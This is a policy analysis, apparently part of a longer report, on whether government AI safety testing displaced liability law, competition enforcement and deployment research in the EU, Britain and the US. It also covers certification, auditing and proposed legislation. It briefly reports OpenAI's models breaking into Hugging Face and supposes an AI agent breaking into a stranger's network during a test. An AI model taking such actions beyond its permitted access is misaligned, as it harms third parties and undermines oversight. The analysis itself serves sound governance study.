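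### The EU's AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, 14 months before the first safety institute opened, the European Commission proposed a directive to help people win compensation for harm involving AI. Suppose a company's software rejects a job applicant, who suspects that it marks down people with foreign-sounding names. She cannot see how the software works, so she would struggle to prove anything in court. The directive would have helped her in two ways:

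- Once she had shown that her claim was plausible, the court could have ordered the company to hand over documents about the software.
- If the documents showed that the company had neglected a legal duty, such as checking its training data, the court could have presumed that this neglect led to her rejection. The presumption was rebuttable, so the company could still have won by showing that it would have rejected her anyway.

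Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), however, points to a passage suggesting that the directive did not cover harm from a human decision when the AI system had only supplied information or a recommendation. The applicant might have got no help from the directive if a recruiter had looked at the software's score before turning her down, unless the courts had read the passage narrowly.

The directive never became law. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running record of the proposal, legislators suspended their discussions until they had adopted the AI Act. The Commission sent them an updated text in July 2024 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October.

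The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the directive was that it foresaw no agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) reports that the technology industry had also been pressing for simpler regulation. The announcement came just after Vice President Vance attacked European AI rules in Paris, though the directive's future had already looked doubtful, according to Verfassungsblog. Axel Voss, the member of parliament in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin.

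None of these explanations involves model testing. Other legislation did hinder the directive, first by delaying discussions and then by making it look less necessary. In October 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for defective software even if they were not at fault. The EU passed one new liability law and dropped another while governments elsewhere were opening safety institutes.

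The law that passed is a poor replacement for the one that was withdrawn. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help the job applicant. Verfassungsblog concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. The critics are right that a gap in liability remains, but testing did not cause it.

### Liability in Britain and the United States

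Britain is a better place to look for displacement than the EU, because it chose to evaluate models and put off legislation, while the EU's AI Office both evaluates models and regulates developers. But Britain had already put off liability before it began testing. In a white paper in March 2023, the government wrote that it was too soon to make decisions about liability for AI. This was a month before ministers announced the taskforce and several months before the taskforce turned to testing. The government would probably have kept waiting without AISI, though the institute may have made the wait easier to defend.

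Parliament has dealt with liability where the product was easier to define. Under a 2018 law, insurers must compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself. The Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way such a car drives and places duties on the company behind it. Liability is harder to assign for a general-purpose model, which may pass through three companies before it harms somebody, than for a self-driving car, which has one obvious purpose and an insurer. This difficulty explains the lack of a liability law for general-purpose models at least as well as testing does. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took on a review of product liability.

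In the United States, compensation is mostly a matter for state law and the courts, which acted before the safety institute had finished its work. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used heavily before he killed himself. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat floated a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers on the same day that a senior Senate Democrat presented a plan for catastrophic risks. Members of Congress can evidently work on liability and catastrophic risks at the same time, although they have passed neither proposal.

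A government test could even help someone who sues. If AISI had told a developer that its safeguards failed within hours, a victim's lawyer could argue that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway. The lawyer would need to know about the test, which is another reason it matters who controls publication.

There is good evidence that testing did not crowd out liability law in Europe, and little sign that it did in Britain or America. The more realistic worry is what happens when test results are used in court.

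### How a certificate could help a company in court

Some American states have begun to write private testing into law. Fathom, a think tank that says it takes no money from corporations, promotes a system of independent verification organisations. A government would set goals such as child safety or data privacy, and license private bodies to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part.

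Companies would need a reason to seek verification. At a panel in February 2026, Shana Mansbach of Fathom named three: clearer liability, access to insurance, and an advantage over competitors without a certificate (summarised in Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). On liability, Fathom proposes that verification should create a rebuttable presumption that the company met a heightened standard of care.

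Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he can safely mix two cleaning products, the fumes damage his lungs, and he sues the developer. In an ordinary negligence case, he has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under Fathom's proposal, if a licensed body had verified the chatbot, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. The man could still win, for example with internal messages showing that staff knew about the mistake, but he would need stronger evidence, and the developer would hold most of it.

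The EU's abandoned directive also contained a rebuttable presumption, but it favoured the victim. Once a victim had shown that an AI company broke a rule, the company would have had to rebut the presumption. Fathom's proposal would let the company pay an expert to assess it in advance, and the victim would then have to show why the expert was wrong. Both proposals address the difficulty courts have in telling whether an AI company behaved well.

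### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has enacted a weaker version. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations for a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. Verified companies can present the verification in private lawsuits as evidence for the court to weigh alongside other evidence, but the law does not give them a presumption of care.

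The developer of the chatbot could therefore show its certificate in the man's lawsuit, but only if the verifier's approved programme covered that kind of injury, so a data privacy certificate would not help. The developer could not use the certificate if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. It also could not use the certificate against the state's attorney general, so the certificate would not limit public enforcement.

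The law also addresses some of the known weaknesses of model tests. A verifier must have procedures to reassess a model after a material change to its training data, deployment context or intended use. The department can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the programme was supposed to prevent and the failure exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

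The way pass marks are set is less reassuring. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. But in Connecticut, each would-be verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and target levels. The consumer protection department decides whether to approve the application, but it may struggle to argue with specialists about how often a model can safely fail.

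The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Few lawsuits over a verified model are likely to have reached a verdict by then, so the evaluators will probably know how many companies joined but very little about how the certificates affected victims.

California had a similar debate. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a version of SB 813 would have let developers earn a shield from liability. Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, but Xinhua's account mentions only criteria for designating verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out certain audits. Industry was divided over both laws, with OpenAI supporting them and the Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposing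 them.

### Who picks and pays the certifier

The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Suppose three verifiers approved under Connecticut's rules accept up to one dangerous answer in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 conversations respectively. A developer whose model gives one in 5,000 would pass only with the first, so it would hire that one. The two stricter verifiers would lose business and might then relax their standards.

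The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage, whereas a certifier has usually collected its fee by then, so the insurer has a better reason to be strict. But too few insurers may be willing to take part. Mansbach told the panel that insurers were refusing to cover products that use AI. A legal requirement might create a market for such cover, or it might leave small developers unable to trade.

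In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) support private auditing but share much of this concern. They want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, as long as victims still have someone to sue. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

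Safety institutes compare fairly well with vendors that developers select. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the case when it claims that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors they select, because no developer selects AISI or CAISI. Developers control the institutes' access to unreleased models, but they can't switch from AISI to a more lenient British institute.

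The institutes may still affect these court cases indirectly. In Connecticut, applicants must explain how their methods align, where appropriate, with guidance from bodies such as NIST. A voluntary guide to running benchmarks could therefore shape the certificate that a developer shows to a jury. That could make some lawsuits harder to win, though it would not be crowding out, because the guide takes no money or staff from liability law. Critics who care about liability have more reason to worry about this influence than about AISI's budget.

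### What the competition authorities did

Competition authorities in Britain and America did more work on market structure after 2023 than before, which suggests that testing did not crowd it out.

In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published an update to its first report on large AI models. It found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA also examined five deals between large technology companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic. It concluded that four fell outside British merger law and that the fifth, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, did not seem to threaten competition.

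In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. The American safety institute began work only weeks later. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff said that the investors had gained rights to share revenue or be consulted, and that developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch supplier and for rivals to get computing power and engineers.

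Britain's Parliament gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) more power while leaving AISI with none. A law passed in May 2024 lets the CMA impose special rules on the most powerful digital companies. In October 2025 the CMA used it to designate Google's search business, including the AI summaries above search results but not the Gemini assistant. The Act is evidence against the view that testing made ministers less willing to pass other technology laws.

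Critics can reply, largely correctly, that the authorities studied a great deal and changed little, but other factors explain this better than testing does. Merger law was not designed for partnerships in which nobody buys a company. And in January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business.

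The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is stronger evidence for the critics. In it, the administration gave CAISI a larger role in evaluating models and told the FTC, a competition authority, to review investigations begun under President Biden, in case they unduly burdened AI innovation. But the administration could have restrained the FTC without a testing office, and it presented both measures as ways to help American AI companies.

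The safety institutes were never meant to do this work. In November 2023 the British government listed AISI's functions as evaluations, research and the exchange of information. Unlike the CMA and FTC, AISI can't demand a company's contracts. In 2023 the AI Now Institute criticised the separation between efforts to use audits or company data for competition purposes and the wider debate about algorithmic accountability. But that separation also makes it less likely that testing crowded out competition work, because different officials did the two jobs, with different budgets and legal powers.

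On this record, testing did not crowd out public work on market structure. The evidence against crowding out is stronger for market structure than for liability or deployment research.

### Public money for studying AI in use

Deployment research is harder to judge because no government publishes its total spending on it. Several British programmes give a rough idea. All of them support research on how AI affects people or organisations that use it, though they also fund some technical work.

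| British programme | Started | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | 2020 | £33 million |
| Bridging Responsible AI Divides | 2022 | £8.5 million, later raised to £15.9 million |
| Responsible AI UK | 2023 | £31 million |
| AISI's systemic safety grants | 2024 | Up to £8.5 million |

The government committed about £42 million to these programmes before 2023 and about £47 million from 2023 onwards, nearly a fifth of it promised by AISI itself. Funding therefore did not collapse when testing began. Responsible AI UK has since backed projects on AI in policing and on language models in medicine and law, the sort of settings that critics say governments neglect.

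However, the balance of funding shifted heavily towards testing. In 2022 Britain had no programme for testing unreleased models. AISI now receives £66 million a year, more than all commitments to deployment research since 2023 combined. Critics can fairly call these priorities poor, but that doesn't show that testing crowded out deployment research, because the Treasury might have spent the money on hospitals or roads if Parliament had refused to fund AISI.

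The best evidence of displacement is what happened to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which belonged to the same department as the taskforce. In September 2023, the month the taskforce presented its new advisory board, the department disbanded the centre's own board. The centre kept working, and that autumn it opened a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI systems, with up to £400,000 in prizes and grants, while the taskforce had 250 times as much money. In February 2024 the department renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

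The timing suggests that ministers and senior officials had moved their attention from algorithms already in use to models not yet released, but it does not show that testing models made them lose interest in the centre. The terms of the centre's board members had run out, and a government preparing for a summit on extreme risks might have lost interest even if it had never tested a model. Letters or minutes from that summer could settle the question.

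American figures are less complete. In 2019 the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for work on fairness in AI. In May 2023 the foundation and NIST announced $20 million over five years for an institute that studies trustworthy AI in law and society. In 2025 the foundation cancelled more than 1,000 grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because the administration objected to their subjects. The cancellations did far more damage to research on AI's social effects than an office with $10 million could have.

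Other agencies continued to examine deployment. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. California's legislature passed its auditing laws in the same session as a bill on automated decisions about workers. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) says the bill would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

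Testing probably drew some political attention away from deployment research in Britain in 2023. There is no good evidence that it also drew away funding, and AISI has paid for some of this research and done a little itself. The critics' claim is stronger for deployment research than for liability or market structure, but it remains unproven.

### Critics who fear extinction

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* applies the idea of crowding out mainly to campaigners and their donors. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and argues as follows:

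1. A test makes people safer only if the law stops a developer from building or releasing a model that fails.
2. No such law exists.
3. People who fear extinction should therefore work on getting the law passed, but many of them have gone into testing instead.
4. Testing also puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous when the developer should have to show that it is safe.

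The second step is nearly true. Even when the US government blocked Fable 5, it acted after a warning from Amazon, not because the model had failed an institute's test. The first step is too strong, since OpenAI fixed the weaknesses AISI found in GPT-5 without being legally required to.

Several readers replied in the comments that evaluators make laws easier to pass. A legislature that wants to restrict dangerous models needs somebody to identify them, and making developers cooperate with competent evaluators who already exist takes less political will than creating a new authority and hoping it works out the details. One commenter compared this with American drug regulation, where Congress greatly strengthened the Food and Drug Administration in 1962, after a disaster but also after decades of weaker laws.

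There is some evidence for this reply. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out situations in which developers need independent assessments. Connecticut and California could hardly have legislated for verifiers and auditors if nobody knew how to test a model. But California's AB 1405 mainly restricts auditors, and Connecticut's pilot is voluntary for developers. Britain has the most experienced public evaluators and still has no law. Existing evaluators seem to make it easier to write laws about evaluation, but such laws fall short of a binding limit on what developers may build.

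The essay gives no figures for the money or people that moved from campaigning to testing. It also recommends ControlAI as a better use of both, so its author has a stake in whether testing crowded out campaigning. Campaigning and testing have grown together. By December 2025 ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. In November 2026 a warning from AISI helped persuade the prime minister to seek an international agreement, which is much closer to what the essay's author wants than anything in the institute's remit.

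The author's argument that testing displaced other work is stronger for money than for people. A researcher who is good at breaking into simulated computer networks may be a poor lobbyist, but a donor can spend the same million dollars on either testing or lobbying. Comparing what the main donors have spent on evaluations and on campaigns for binding limits would show how lopsided the spending is. To show displacement, the author would also need to know what those donors would have funded if nobody had offered them evaluations to fund.

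## What legal powers and a wider remit would change

Cutting back on testing would not restore liability law or competition policy if testing did not crowd them out. Most critics of the institutes don't ask for less testing. They want laws that make developers open their models to testers and act on bad results, and tests of the products people use.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute set out the fullest version in May 2024. It proposed four changes:

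- Developers would have to give AISI and other regulators access to models, training data and documentation, including estimates of energy and water use and information on labour practices. Britain could make this a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people.
- AISI and the regulators of particular sectors could block a model or product that seemed too unsafe, or remove it from the market.
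- AISI would help those regulators test AI products in particular settings. It would also study the people and decisions behind a system, and cover systems that are not among the most advanced.
- The government would spend more. Established safety regulators typically cost over £100 million a year, and AI might cost more still, so industry might have to pay fees.

Each change answers one complaint and leaves others standing.

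| Reform | Complaint it answers | Complaint that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory access | Developers decide what testers see | A model test still reveals little about many products |
| Power to block | Developers can ignore a bad result | A few firms still control the technology |
| Work with sector regulators | Institutes mostly study models | Victims may still struggle to win compensation |
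| More money, partly from fees | Testers lack the resources to study products | Testers still depend on the industry |

A blocking power could even make the market more concentrated. Suppose a compulsory review costs a developer £5 million in staff time and computing. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that makes £10 billion a year, but 25% for a start-up that makes £20 million. The start-up may also run out of money while it waits for a decision.

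Legislators can reduce this burden by requiring less of small developers. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, an American bill from July 2026, set requirements that rose with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small company can still build a dangerous model, and it would face lighter requirements under this approach.

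Fees can also give companies influence over their regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and it negotiates targets with them for how quickly it will review their drugs. A fee fixed by law is still safer than a gift of computing power, because a company that dislikes a test result cannot withdraw the fee.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

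The Ada Lovelace Institute bases its case for a blocking power on how medicines are regulated. A drug company has to meet a regulator's standards for quality and evidence before it can sell a drug. Companies influence those standards, for example by helping to choose what a clinical trial measures, but the regulator has the final say. The institute concludes that testing is "only meaningful" when a regulator has a legal power of approval. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI fixed the weaknesses AISI found in GPT-5 even though AISI had no such power.

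The comparison with drugs fails when the regulator has to decide, because a drug has a stated use and a general-purpose model does not. An official who wanted to block a model would have to weigh the help it gives millions of people with homework, software and letters to landlords against a small chance that somebody uses it to make a weapon, and no trial measures both. Even voice cloning, the institute's own example of something to block, is common in fraud but can also preserve the voice of a patient who is losing the ability to speak.

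The critique also undermines this reform. If testing a model cannot show that it is safe, a regulator that required proof of safety could never approve one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's longer report from July 2024 comes close to this conclusion, ranking licensing as the least workable use of evaluations.

A regulator could avoid the problem with a narrower power to block a model when a test finds a danger specified in law. It would allow other models without declaring them safe. Tests can support this kind of decision because a single dangerous result is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, even though a clean result is not strong evidence that it is safe.

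The comparison with medicines approval works much better for products that have a stated use. Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge letters. A regulator could require a trial in 20 wards, give the tool to ten of them at random, and count the letters with a serious mistake in each group. Medicines approval is therefore a better argument for involving sector regulators than for letting a safety institute block general-purpose models.

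### The case for keeping research and enforcement apart

Araujo and colleagues call the first institutes' relationship with industry "productively close", but add that this closeness might affect the institutes' impartiality. They also argue that sector-specific agencies will handle most of AI's effects better, but that governments benefit from a body devoted to the most advanced models because those models change so fast. These observations support keeping the institutes as research bodies, because developers may cooperate more with a body that cannot punish them, and its staff can concentrate on technical work.

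An engineer at a developer might mention on a call with a contact at AISI that a new model behaved oddly in training. If AISI could block the release, the company's lawyers would want to join the call, and the engineer would probably say less. AISI would also need its own lawyers, and its researchers would spend time defending their decisions in court.

Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) gives some support to this view. It describes AISI as the only well-resourced institute, and as successful in building partnerships with leading developers to ensure access. But a lack of legal powers does not guarantee cooperation. In 2024, most leading developers had not given AISI the access it wanted.

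The argument is also stronger against a power to block releases than against a right of access to models. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence after a crash, but its job is to find the cause, not to assign blame. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, licenses airlines. AISI could have a similar right to examine models while another body decided what to do about its findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2026 proposal for a dedicated regulator is closer to this arrangement than its 2024 plan to let AISI block releases itself.

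A wider remit also has drawbacks. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts find the institutes too specialised, while others worry that they duplicate existing bodies. If AISI began testing hospital tools on its own, it would address the first concern but add to the second, and it would know less about hospitals than the medicines regulator does. Working with the regulator would make better use of what each knows.

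Brundage and colleagues would also widen the work from the model to the whole company. Private auditors would examine a developer's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, with access to staff and confidential records. They argue that testing models and systems is not enough, because even a model that never leaves the company can cause harm.

The plan defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Audit findings would expire when the conditions behind them changed, which would help when the version sold differs from the version tested. A hospital could not learn from these audits whether a particular product works on its wards.

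### The EU's powers

The European Union chose to combine research and enforcement. Its AI Office studies general-purpose models and, since 2 August 2026, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the companies that develop them. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business report, lists the main powers:

- The office can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model and require access to it.
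- It can order a company to correct a problem or withdraw a model.
- It can fine a company that does not comply.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

These powers are broad, but a developer can release a general-purpose model in Europe without the AI Office's permission, whereas a new medicine needs approval before it can be sold.

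The law also centres on model testing. It requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, so much of what the institutes do voluntarily becomes a duty for companies. It covers a somewhat wider range of risks than AISI does. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these developers must address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as cyber-attacks and loss of human control. Threats to fundamental rights include discrimination, which Britain dropped from AISI's remit.

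Developers still play a large part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law, each developer first defines the level of risk it will accept. The AI Office can now challenge a weak definition, which AISI cannot do.

### What the EU has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The office expected companies to have checked whether the rules applied to them, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Developers of the riskiest models received extra questions.

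Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, says the office's approach before August was "very cooperative". This is some evidence against the fear that companies will not work with a regulator, although the office could not yet fine anyone.

Enforcement has therefore begun with paperwork. The AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer or published a model evaluation of its own, though four months is too short to expect much of either. The law encourages starting with paperwork, because the office can usually evaluate a model for compliance only when the documents it has demanded are not enough.

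The more promising change is that the office has opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on another company's model. A firm that makes a recruitment tool could report that the model's developer had not given it the documents it needed, which a laboratory test would not reveal. These reports cannot be used to measure how often a product fails, but they can help officials decide what to investigate.

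Legal power does not guarantee that a government hears about problems promptly. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. The office could not yet enforce the rules, so the next serious incident will be a better test of whether its powers help it learn of problems promptly.

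The office is also short of testers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The EU can compel a developer to hand over a model but may struggle to examine it thoroughly, while Britain has more people to examine models but no power to demand access to them.

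The EU's rules on AI in use are taking effect later than its rules on models. The AI Act sets separate requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and these come closest to what critics mean by deployment context. Legislators have postponed some of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. National authorities will do much of the enforcement. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission who their contact points would be, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so.

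So far, legal powers have had much more effect on what European officials can ask for than on how anyone tests AI. If the high-risk rules take effect on time, they could shift attention from models to products more than the power to fine model developers has.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had drafted three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill.

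| Bill | Who tests the models | Rules on release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to medicines approval, and it shares the difficulty of deciding what a model is being approved for. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on outside organisations to do the testing, so much also depends on who chooses and pays them.

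The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards what the critics want. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. This would answer the complaint that governments look at models too late.

Evaluators who work inside a company may come to share its views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, limits how long each inspector can stay at the same site. A similar rule would suit AI evaluators, though it would be harder to follow because they would have only a handful of leading developers to move between.

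Hashim and colleagues also single out the SAFE AI Act for its liability rules, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's network during a test, the victim could seek damages from the developer. The rule might do less for a job applicant rejected by biased software, because the employer was using the software as intended. None of the measures that Hashim and colleagues describe deals with market structure.

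Another provision would go well beyond testing by letting CAISI make companies set, and stick to, limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would require incident reports and introduce civil penalties.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. At the rate AISI has found in some areas, AI performance would rise nearly fivefold over those 18 months. The bill has one Republican backer. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors of all three proposals will probably have to introduce them in the next Congress.

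Legal powers also depend on the staff available to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a proposed system of compulsory checks before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The White House's task force on advanced AI has meanwhile given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors from the private sector.

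### Developers can shape laws too

Moving from voluntary testing to legislation would not end the argument about industry influence. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were.

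Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. The thresholds resemble those in the Californian and New York laws, so Anthropic did not invent lenient ones for itself. But a company that helps write the law can influence who may act against it, and that influence matters at least as much as whether a government test is voluntary.

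In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in a letter asking Senate leaders for compulsory independent audits and binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". These demands go further than the emerging approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, in which laws mainly require companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A company can comply fully with such a law while setting the standard it has to meet.

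### Britain has no law yet

AISI still has no legal right to see a model. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise more vaguely that July, but it has not introduced a bill. In 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but bills like his from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

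In November 2026 the prime minister announced a cabinet committee and a search for an international agreement, but no legislation. The strongest pressure to legislate now comes from a committee of MPs, which listed ten gaps in Britain's approach that month. Two of the gaps are the lack of legal access to models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous activity. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for very similar powers two and a half years earlier. The government normally answers such reports within two months, so a reply is due by mid-January 2027.
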